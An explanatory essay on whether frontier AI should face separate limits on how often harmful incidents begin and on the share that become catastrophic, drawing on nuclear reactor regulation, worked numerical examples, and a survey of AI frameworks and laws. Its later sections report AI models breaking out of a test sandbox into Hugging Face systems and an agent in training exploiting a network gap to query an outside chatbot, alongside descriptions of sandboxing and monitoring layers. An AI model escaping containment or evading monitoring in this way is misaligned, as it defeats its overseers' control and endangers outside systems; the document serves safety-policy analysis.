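# Separate limits on how often AI incidents begin and on the share that become catastrophic

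## How reactor regulation limits core damage and release separately

Nuclear regulators in many countries set two limits on the estimated frequency of accidents at a power reactor. One covers accidents that severely damage the core, which holds the fuel, and the other covers accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material into the surroundings. A large release normally follows core damage, but regulators wanted both limits so that a plant would not rely only on preventing accidents and have no dependable protection if prevention failed. Developers and governments face a similar choice over advanced AI. They could set one limit on how often a catastrophe may happen, or they could limit how often harmful incidents begin and, separately, the share of those incidents that become catastrophic.

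Reactor regulators have worked with limits of this general kind for more than thirty years, and the details are messier than that summary suggests.

### From a broken pipe to a release

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the fuel. If a large pipe in the cooling system breaks, risk analysts call the break an initiating event. They estimate how many such breaks to expect per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year.

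The break alone harms nobody outside the plant. Emergency systems should push fresh water onto the fuel, and they almost always would. But pumps and power supplies can fail, and operators can make mistakes. If enough goes wrong at once, the fuel overheats and the core loses its shape or, in the worst cases, melts. In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh similarly defines a severe accident as a very rare event caused by multiple failures. To calculate the core damage frequency, analysts multiply the frequency of each kind of initiating event by the probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core, and add up the results.

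Between a damaged core and the public stands the containment, a strong, leak-tight structure around the reactor. It may hold or it may not. The probability that it fails, given core damage, is the conditional containment failure probability. This quantity has no "per year" in it: it is a plain fraction of core damage accidents. So:

frequency of containment failure = core damage frequency × conditional containment failure probability

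As an example with invented numbers, if the pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 50, the break adds 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year to core damage frequency. If the containment fails in a tenth of those accidents, the break adds 1 in 500,000 per reactor-year to the frequency of containment failure.

Containment can fail without causing a large early release, because the material may leak slowly or escape only after people nearby have left. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore counts large early releases rather than all containment failures. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) defines a large early release as a rapid, unmitigated escape of airborne radioactive material before off-site emergency measures take effect, so that people nearby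 could suffer early health effects. Large release frequency counts large releases regardless of timing.

Probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind all these estimates, makes the same division. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026) explain in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* that a Level 1 assessment stops at core damage and a Level 2 assessment at the release. A Level 3 assessment continues to doses and deaths. *Quantitative safety goals and criteria as a basis for decision making* compares preventing core damage to avoiding a car collision, and the containment to an air bag, while acknowledging that core damage is much worse than a collision.

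### The American numbers

For operating plants, the NRC uses reference figures of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage frequency and 1 in 100,000 for large early release frequency. It applies them when a plant wants to change the terms of its licence. The NRC would not normally consider a change that raises core damage frequency by more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year or large early release frequency by more than 1 in a million. Smaller increases, unless they are very small, go forward only if the plant can show that its total stays under the relevant figure.

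"Limit" is a slightly too strong word for these figures. They are in a regulatory guide, which plants do not have to follow if they can justify another method, and the NRC describes the lines between the guide's regions as intentionally blurry. Gordon and colleagues list both American figures as objectives.

The Commission set its safety goals in 1986 in terms of health, before it had either figure: a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people nearby already face, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. According to *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), the Commission approved the core damage figure in June 1990 as a subsidiary benchmark for accident prevention. Callan also describes how NRC staff later worked backwards from the accidental-death goal to the release figure, using assessments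 that followed accidents through to off-site harm.

Both ceilings are frequencies, and they do not fix a maximum share of core damage accidents that may end in a large early release. The ceiling for releases is a tenth of the ceiling for core damage, so a plant exactly at both would have a large early release in a tenth of its core damage accidents. But a plant that damages its core once in 100,000 reactor-years could have a large early release every time without exceeding either ceiling.

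During some shutdown work, a plant does not maintain its containment function, so the NRC's release guideline is not practical. The NRC then lets the plant keep the risk equivalent by using a stricter core damage guideline, for example 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the guideline used with containment.

*The Containment Performance Goal, External Events Sequences* (Taylor, 1992) traces the history of a limit on the fraction itself. NRC staff proposed that the probability of the mitigation systems failing should not exceed about 0.1 once core damage has begun. They defined failure as a loss of containment integrity with uncontrolled leakage substantially greater than the design allows. On 26 June 1990 the Commission approved a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1 as a basis for guidance on "evolutionary" reactors, meaning new designs that refined existing ones.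 It told the staff not to impose the figure as a requirement or let it discourage accident prevention, and it allowed an engineering test instead, such as whether the containment holds for 24 hours.

In the United States, this limit on the fraction applies to a reactor mostly before it first loads fuel. Under the 2018 guidance, companies that apply for approval of a new design or for a combined licence use core damage frequency, large release frequency and conditional containment failure probability. By the time they first load fuel, they should switch to the two frequencies for operating plants. The NRC keeps a separate engineering objective for the containment after that.

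A newer, optional American licensing route may bypass these numbers. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* gives its effective date as 29 April 2026, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) confirms that the older routes remain. Developers who take the new route can use risk metrics that suit their own design, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. That makes sense for reactors unlike today's. For example, "core damage" is not an obvious thing to count in a reactor whose fuel is already liquid.

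### The same pair in other countries

Other regulators use the same two stages with different numbers. The figures below are from the international survey that Gordon and colleagues summarise, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Country | Core damage, per reactor-year | Release or containment failure, per reactor-year | Implied fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (large early release) | 0.1 |
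| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 (100 TBq of caesium-137) | 0.05 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 (containment failure) | 0.1 |
| Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 (100 TBq of caesium-137) | 0.01 |

Caesium-137 is a long-lived radioactive fission product that contaminates land, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion radioactive decays per second. Finland's figures are binding limits for new plants and objectives for existing ones, while Japan's are all objectives. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden have set no numerical criteria.

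Japan's implied fraction for the same reactor is a tenth if the bad outcome is a failed containment, and a hundredth if it is a release of a stated size. Finland's two frequency limits also imply a fraction, but its regulator limits a fraction in words as well, by wanting accidents in which the containment fails early to make only a "small contribution" to core damage frequency.

For new light-water reactors, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011) found that most countries applied limits of 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for large release, which again implies a limit of one large release for every ten core-damage accidents. It also found that the definition of "large release" varied from country to country, so countries with the same numerical limit may not have been limiting the same thing. The 1986 US policy statement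 proposed a general guideline of one large release per million reactor-years, for further study. Callan recounts that NRC staff could not define a large release at that frequency without making the guideline much stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and that the Commission let them abandon the work in 1993.

### Why regulators wanted both

The underlying idea is defence in depth, which means using several successive protections so that safety does not depend on any single one. The NRC works with four layers. The plant's design should keep disturbances rare, its safety systems should stop a disturbance from damaging the core, the containment should hold the radioactive material if the core is damaged anyway, and siting and evacuation should protect people if the material escapes. The agency wants a "reasonable balance" among the layers, which does not mean equal shares.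 Core damage frequency depends on the first two layers, and conditional containment failure probability measures how likely the third is to fail once the core is damaged.

A limit on final harm alone would not set that balance. In 1996 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that reviews the NRC's safety work, pointed out that the health goals on their own could permit a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of a hundred reactors would have a core damage accident about once a decade, and would rely on containment to protect people nearby each time. The committee wanted to keep the core damage frequency goal of 1 in 10,000 and promote it to a fundamental goal. In a later letter, it described this change as a way to balance prevention and mitigation.

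NRC staff also worried that a core damage goal without a figure for release might imply that prevention mattered most, and that a plant with poor mitigation could still meet both the core damage goal and the health goals. Shirley Ann Jackson, then the NRC's chairman, pointed to a practical problem, which was that several operating plants missed the core damage figure of 1 in 10,000 in their own assessments. In the 1998 paper, the staff made no recommendation either way.

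The other reason for separate limits is that the estimates are uncertain. If analysts could calculate the frequency of large releases exactly, the balance between prevention and containment would matter much less. The physical processes after a core melts are highly variable, so Callan's paper counts it as an advantage of core damage frequency that the calculation stops before them. Analysts also have no explicit way to include the quality of a plant's management, and they cannot include a failure mechanism that nobody has thought of. The NRC values defence in depth particularly as protection against those unforeseen failures. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns against comparing these calculated frequencies with rates based on counted events, such as road accidents.

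In 1997, NRC staff wanted Westinghouse to add a containment spray system, at extra cost, to the AP600, a reactor design that relied on passive safety features. The spray washes radioactive particles out of the air after a severe accident. Westinghouse answered that the design already met the criteria for prevention and mitigation, including the safety goals, so the extra system was unjustified. The advisory committee had not finished checking that claim and said it might well be true, but it sided with the staff. It reasoned that if all the uncertainty could be quantified, one could simply compare the design with the figures for core damage and large early release. Because a large part of the uncertainty could not be quantified, the committee favored adding the spray, which would give operators a way to intervene.

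Regulators have not always followed this philosophy in practice. Nourbakhsh observes that American decisions about severe accidents mostly concerned making them less likely rather than coping with them, on the assumption that defence in depth had already made them rare enough. The 2011 Fukushima accident led the NRC to re-examine that. The reactor precedent therefore gives fairly good support for asking about containment separately, but weaker support for expecting regulators who do so to give prevention and containment equal attention.

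### From reactors to frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of such models names the severe harms it wants to avoid, such as help with building a biological weapon, and commits to tests and safeguards against them. Every such framework involves a risk tolerance, even if it gives no numbers. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk, stated as likelihood and severity, that a developer or regulator will accept. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gathers numerical tolerances from bridges, aircraft, reactors and other fields, and argues that tolerance for the risk from superintelligence should be considerably lower than for a skyscraper's collapse. It lists tolerances for core damage and large release side by side but does not propose a similar pair of limits for AI. It also objects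 in advance to "regulation asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", an objection that applies to both numbers in a rule with two limits.

When the reactor idea is applied to AI, a harmful incident corresponds to core damage and a catastrophe to a large release. Incident frequency is the number of harmful incidents of a defined kind that begin per year or per unit of use. The escalation share is the fraction of those incidents that become catastrophes, and multiplying the two gives catastrophe frequency. In another invented example, 20 incidents a year and an escalation share of 1 in 1,000 would mean one catastrophe every 50 years on average. Paired limits would cap incident frequency and escalation share, so they are closer to the 1990 containment figure than to the two frequencies for operating plants.

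The mapping from reactors to AI is provisional because an AI incident has no natural boundary like core damage, so people have to define one. Core damage is a physical state that engineers can recognise in a wrecked plant. It marks the point where the systems that protect the fuel have failed and the building has to contain what escapes.

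## What two limits rule out that one limit allows

If people have drawn this boundary for AI and can tell when a harmful incident has begun, some developers would pass a single cap on how often catastrophes happen but fail a pair of limits on how often incidents begin and what share become catastrophic. Whether excluding these developers makes anyone safer depends mostly on how their risk estimates might be wrong.

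### Catastrophes as a fraction of a stream of incidents

Picture the incidents as marks on a timeline. Safeguards stop most of them from going further, and the few that get through become catastrophes. If N incidents begin in t years and D of them become catastrophes, then:

D / t = (N / t) × (D / N)

Over a long enough period, N / t settles at the incident frequency and D / N settles at the escalation share. That gives:

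catastrophe frequency = incident frequency × escalation share

Suppose 40 incidents begin in 20 years and 2 of them become catastrophes. Multiplying the rate of 2 incidents a year by the catastrophic share of 0.05 gives 0.1 catastrophes a year. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, derive the same formula for an earlier stage of reactor accidents, where the rate of initiating events is multiplied by the share that lead to core damage.

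Multiplying the rate of incidents by the share that become catastrophic is hard to dispute as a way of counting past catastrophes. But if no catastrophe has happened yet, analysts have to estimate the share from what they know about the safeguards. They often use the fraction of time that the safeguards are down. If that is 1 percent of the year, they assume that 1 percent of incidents will happen while the safeguards are down. This works if incidents form a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a constant average rate. It can fail if an incident also disables the safeguards, as when the tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators.

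Wortman and colleagues conclude that the calculated figure for core damage frequency is too low, that nobody has the data to say by how much, and that regulators should not use it. They would prefer well-developed prescriptive rules. They also doubt that core damage always has a fixed rate, since engineers keep finding and correcting faults in the plant.

Their claim that the error is always in one direction seems too strong. A plant that switches off safeguards for maintenance only in quiet periods could have fewer incidents than usual while they are off, and the shortcut would then overstate the risk. But the general warning holds, and it applies to AI at least as much, because developers keep changing their models. The warning is not a reason to prefer one limit to two, because a regulator with a single ceiling still needs an estimate of the same product.

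In the examples below, a frequency is the expected number of events in the coming year. A catastrophe frequency of 0.0001 is almost the same as a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that year. Under a Poisson process, a frequency of 1 means only a 63 percent chance of at least one event.

### Three developers under one ceiling

Say the regulator sets a ceiling of 0.0001 catastrophes a year. Three imaginary developers meet it exactly, each in its own way.

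| Developer | Incidents a year | Escalation share | Catastrophes a year | Result under limits of 0.001 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (prevention and mitigation) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | Passes |
| B (prevention only) | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | Fails on share |
| C (mitigation only) | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Fails on incidents |

B is expected to have an incident once in 10,000 years, but any incident will be a catastrophe. C has an incident every year and contains all but 1 in 10,000 of them. With only one limit, the regulator has no reason to prefer any of the three. With limits of 0.001 incidents a year and an escalation share of 0.1, only A passes.

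Those two limits multiply to 0.0001, so a developer who meets both must also meet the original ceiling. A developer can meet the ceiling without meeting both limits, as B and C show. On a graph with incident frequency on one axis and escalation share on the other, the single ceiling allows everything under a curve, while the paired limits allow only a rectangle under that curve, with one corner touching it at A's position. The paired limits rule out the two ends of the curve, where a developer relies almost entirely on prevention or almost entirely on mitigation.

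Reactor regulators have debated nearly the same comparison. In January 2000, members of the NRC's advisory committees on reactors and on nuclear waste met to discuss defence in depth. The NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000) include a slide from Norman Eisenberg, an NRC adviser, showing two systems that both met a risk goal of 1 in 10,000 but differed in their defence in depth. Thomas Kress, who co-chaired the meeting, wanted to divide the risk reduction explicitly between core damage frequency and conditional containment failure probability. He accepted that the division was a value judgement, and suggested that more hazardous activities might call for more weight on prevention.

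One reason to cap incidents applies even if the estimates are accurate. George Apostolakis, another committee member, argued at the meeting that core damage is undesirable in itself. So is C's yearly incident, which harms people even when it stays small. This supports the limit on incident frequency but gives no reason to exclude B, which has the fewest incidents.

### Which mistakes the second limit covers

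Paired limits do not protect against a simple proportional error in the estimates, although protection against error is a natural argument for them. If all three developers have ten times as many incidents as they estimated, A has 0.01 incidents a year, B has 0.001 and C has 10. Multiplied by their escalation shares, these rates give each developer 0.001 catastrophes a year. If the share is ten times the estimate instead, A and C again have 0.001 catastrophes a year, but B stays at 0.0001 because its share was already 1 and cannot go higher. A has gained nothing from having two kinds of safeguard, and B is slightly better off because only one of its estimates can be too low.

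A complete failure is different. Each developer has a safety argument, a reasoned case that its measures work as well as it claims, for prevention, mitigation or both. Suppose a developer has one incident a year if its argument for prevention is worthless, and every incident becomes a catastrophe if its argument for mitigation is worthless. John Garrick, the meeting's other co-chair, proposed a similar exercise for reactors, which was to calculate core damage frequency with and without each safety system to see how much that system contributes.

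| Developer | Catastrophes a year if prevention fails | Catastrophes a year if mitigation fails | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.001 and 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| B (0.0001 and 1) | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| C (1 and 0.0001) | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Even split (0.01 and 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, A has a catastrophe every ten years, while B and C each have one every year because B lacks mitigation as a backup and C lacks prevention.

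The developer in the last row does better than A, and no other split that exactly meets the ceiling does better. If prevention fails, there is one incident a year, so the catastrophe frequency equals the escalation share. If mitigation fails, the catastrophe frequency equals the incident frequency. The worst outcome is therefore the larger of the developer's two numbers. Their product is fixed at 0.0001, so lowering one raises the other, and the larger number is smallest when both equal 0.01, the square root of 0.0001.

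Under limits of 0.001 and 0.1, this developer would fail for having too many incidents, even though its worst outcome is ten times better than A's. A regulator who borrowed the 0.1 limit from reactor containment would have no particular reason to think it was right for AI.

The best split also depends on how many incidents there would be if prevention failed. With 100 a year, the best split would be 0.1 incidents a year and a share of 0.001. With one a century, A's split would be the best. A regulator would have to estimate this number to set the two limits well, which is hard to do.

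How seriously should anyone take complete failure? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

"Probing the Improbable" considers a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The paper cites a rough indication of how common serious flaws are, an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received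 the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. It treats this rate as a lower bound, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted.

The same reasoning applies to the four developers. Suppose each safety argument has a 1 percent chance of failing completely, independently of the other. A's expected incident frequency is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, and its expected escalation share is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.109. Their product is about 0.0012 catastrophes a year. The figure is 0.0004 for the even split and 0.0101 each for B and C. All four developers now exceed the ceiling of 0.0001, by factors ranging from about four for the even split to about a hundred for B and C.

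This is a good case for two limits, but it depends heavily on the two safety arguments failing independently. Ord and colleagues likewise count a second argument as reducing the danger from a flaw in the first only if the two are independent. If one cause can both start an incident and defeat the safeguards, or if both safety arguments depend on the same faulty test, the arguments can fail together. When both fail, every developer in the table has one catastrophe a year, including the one with the even split. If the arguments always failed together, with the same 1 percent chance, all four developers would have an expected frequency of 0.0101 catastrophes a year, and dividing the work between the two limits would not reduce it.

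Even if the two safeguards are independent, the paired limits are much looser than they would need to be for either safeguard to be sufficient alone. That would require no more than 0.0001 incidents a year and a share of no more than 0.0001 becoming catastrophic. Robert Budnitz, a former NRC research director, raised the equivalent possibility that a nuclear waste repository might have two barriers, each able to meet the standard alone. This would give excellent protection if the argument for one barrier failed, but it could be very expensive.

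### The case for a single ceiling

The main argument against a second limit is its expense. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, favour explicit limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. In the simplest version, a developer may choose any safety measures that bring its estimated risk below the limit. Regulators then do not have to fix the measures in advance while the technology is changing, and developers have a reason to look for cheaper and more effective ones. Much of this argument against prescribing measures also applies to prescribing how much prevention and how much mitigation a developer must have.

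Suppose developers start with one incident a year and an escalation share of 1. Each tenfold cut in incidents costs $10 million, and each tenfold cut in the share costs $50 million. Reaching the ceiling of 0.0001 takes four tenfold cuts. B makes all four through prevention, for $40 million. A makes three through prevention and one through mitigation, for $80 million. The even split costs $120 million, and C's approach costs $200 million. Under a single ceiling, developers would copy B. Separate limits of 0.001 incidents a year and 0.1 on the share would require A's approach instead, which would double their costs without lowering the estimated catastrophe frequency.

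A developer with $80 million could spend it all on prevention, make eight tenfold cuts and claim one catastrophe in 100 million years. If that estimate were right, this would be far safer than A. But if there is a 1 percent chance that the argument for prevention is worthless, the expected frequency is still about 0.01 a year, roughly eight times A's. The efficiency case depends on trustworthy estimates, so it is weak when the estimated risk is too low for anyone to check. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions, and recommend using them only to inform decisions.

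They also describe how American rocket launches moved from several risk limits to one. Explosive debris, toxic release and blast each used to have a limit of 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, a combined limit of 100 in a million, about the same total, replaced them. This is a useful precedent for letting operators trade one risk against another, but it differs from the AI case in how the risks combine. Debris, toxic gas and blast are alternative ways for a launch to hurt people, so their risks add up, whereas prevention and mitigation act one after the other on the same accident, so their effects multiply. Accepting more blast risk in return for less toxic risk therefore doesn't remove a line of defence.

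A second limit can also rule out a safer system. A developer with 0.00001 incidents a year and an escalation share of 0.5 would have 0.000005 catastrophes a year, one-twentieth as many as A, but it would still exceed a share limit of 0.1.

Westinghouse's AP600 shows that this can happen with a real design. The company's slides in the NRC minutes give an estimated core damage frequency of 2.6 in 10 million per reactor-year and a large release frequency of 3.3 in 100 million. The release frequency is about 30 times lower than the safety goal of one in a million. But dividing it by the core damage frequency gives 0.13, so the design would have failed a strict cap of 0.1 on that fraction. A second Westinghouse assessment, which left out the plant's nonsafety equipment, estimated about 25 times as many large releases. The core damage estimate rose even more, so the fraction fell to 0.1 and the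 design would have just met the cap. These estimates make the Commission's 1990 refusal to turn its 0.1 containment figure into a requirement look sensible.

The company also estimated that the containment spray NRC staff wanted would have cut the expected radiation dose to the surrounding population from about 0.008 to 0.004 person-rem a year, where one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person. That benefit is negligible if the estimate is right.

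Budnitz worried that a repository could "flunk" for insufficient defence in depth even though its overall performance was good enough to pass. The applicant might even weaken its best barrier, reducing its share of the protection from 90 percent to 40 percent, to make the design look better balanced. Fixed caps on incident frequency and escalation share would not reward a developer for weakening its mitigation, but they might reward weakening prevention, because extra mild incidents can lower the share that escalates. Gary Vine of the Electric Power Research Institute, which managed the utilities' programme for new reactors, reported that cost-effective designs had typically favoured prevention and that the industry had opposed numerical coupling of defence-in-depth requirements.

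The sharpest disagreement in the meeting papers was between Apostolakis and Dana Powers, who chaired the reactor committee. Powers saw defence in depth as the answer to "what if we are wrong in our analyses", so he thought analysts could not safely use those same analyses to decide where it was needed. Apostolakis objected that analysts would then be under threat however good their work was, and asked why they should bother to improve it. Powers admitted that his view set no natural limit on the number of extra layers. Applied to AI, Powers's argument supports a second limit now, while the estimates are poor. Apostolakis's objection is a good reason to let regulators relax that limit if the estimates improve.

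### When the second limit changes nothing

Sometimes the second limit makes no difference to which developers pass. Every developer meets a share limit of 1, for example. NRC staff proposed something similar at the 2000 meeting, in a draft framework that aimed to keep the frequency of significant off-site doses below one in a million per year. For initiating events that could happen up to once a year, the probability of core damage could be no more than 1 in 10,000, and containment and emergency planning would each have to cut the remaining risk tenfold. For events rarer than once in a million years, the staff set all the later probabilities at 1, so the plant would need no further protection against them.

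More generally, if the limit on incidents is no higher than the ceiling on catastrophes, any developer that meets the incident limit also meets the ceiling, whatever its escalation share. A share limit could still help if developers' incident estimates were wrong, but only if regulators were willing to reject developers like B whose figures already met the ceiling.

The share limit can also be redundant when incidents are common. If ten incidents a year were unavoidable, a ceiling of 0.0001 catastrophes a year would already require a share of 0.00001 or less, so a separate share limit of 0.1 would add no further restriction. An incident limit of 0.001 a year would be impossible to meet. AI regulators could easily face this problem if they counted every small harm as an incident.

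## What frontier AI frameworks and laws limit now

The best-known frontier AI frameworks and laws set no numerical limit on how often incidents may begin or on the share that may become catastrophic, and no AI regulator has yet had to choose such limits. Frontier AI frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do, while laws in California and New York define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Some developers also estimate how likely that harm is.

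### Capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the leading AI companies agreed to define when a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Most used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Of twelve published policies, METR found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

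OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model with a High capability until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.

A company may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model called Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and still planned to release the model. Those safeguards must reduce the risk "sufficiently", a standard that sets no numerical limit on how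 much risk may remain.

Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' cyber thresholds in July 2026. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the wording they collected. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Framework | Decisive words on cyberattacks | What the words limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Capability |
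| OpenAI, Critical | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Likelihood and severity together, with no number |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk limit because it refers to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by size. So a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's version 2.2 described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for it. All three companies do address AI that automates AI research.

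These texts change often. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds, many of them from 2023.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The newer document deals with likelihood more directly. OpenAI estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It sorts capabilities into tiers, adds safety margins and considers the "scale and probability of harm" that would remain. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels", OpenAI does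 not deploy the model without further safeguards.

But it gives no probability at which a risk stops being acceptable. Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is also partly "a holistic judgment". OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has not yet written any for harmful manipulation. An outsider could disagree with OpenAI's decision about a particular model but could not show that the company had exceeded its limit.

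### Laws that define a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the two state laws aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models. Anterola and colleagues summarise the laws' shared definition of catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's version of the definition for California requires the harm to come from a single incident. It omits serious injuries, but gives 50 fatalities only as an example of severe harm.

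These figures set how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but not how rare catastrophes must be. American reactor regulators had the opposite problem with large radioactive releases, for which they had a proposed frequency limit but no workable definition.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers the models they use internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to avoid numerical limits, because it would be easier to hold a developer to a promise of no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years than to a promise to minimise risk sufficiently.

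The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar structure. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the one it wrote for the Code. The company evidently believes that capability tiers and a judgement about the remaining risk can satisfy the Code, though the AI Office may disagree.

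These rules address incidents through reporting requirements. OpenAI's response plan includes the "critical safety incidents" covered by California's law. Its staff determine an incident's cause, scope and impact, then check whether they must report it and by when. Such reports might eventually let a regulator count incidents, but a duty to report each one does not limit how many there may be.

### Layers of protection without limits on each

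OpenAI's recent safety practices resemble reactor regulation more closely than its thresholds do. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet during a cybersecurity test broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes how the company had tightened its safeguards and uses the reactor engineers' term "defence in depth".

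日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes four layers of safety measures in detail. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing restricts the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring checks for strange behaviour so that people can investigate and step in.

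OpenAI relies on different layers as a model moves towards release. During research, it cannot yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Employees then use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox, where it may have access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, automated classifiers and monitoring. Once the public has access, OpenAI also investigates users after the fact, for example by linking suspicious activity across several accounts. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to each new stage.

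The figures 日本時事新聞 reports are response times. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A 35-second stop would not have helped much if people spent most of that time deciding what to do. OpenAI's system now halts the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

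A regulator could base a mitigation requirement on response times. To limit the share of incidents that become catastrophic, it would also need to know how much harm a model can do in 35 seconds or in two and a half hours, and how often monitoring misses an incident completely.

It is also hard to label each of OpenAI's layers as either prevention or mitigation. Suppose a model tries to break out of its sandbox and the sandbox holds. The sandbox has prevented an incident if the incident would begin when the model gets out, but has mitigated one if the incident begins with the attempt.

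OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends that developers write a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case could show that a developer meets limits on how often incidents begin and on the share that become catastrophic, but someone would have to set those limits first.

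### How twelve frameworks scored on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation focused on AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of the 780 resulting scores comes with supporting quotations, reasons and a suggested improvement.

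Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, in numbers or in prose, for deciding when a model had crossed them.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. It would get 54 percent overall and 75 percent on governance, but only 39 percent on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes risk tolerance. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still be under development. If so, the numbers are missing partly because companies do not know how to produce good ones.

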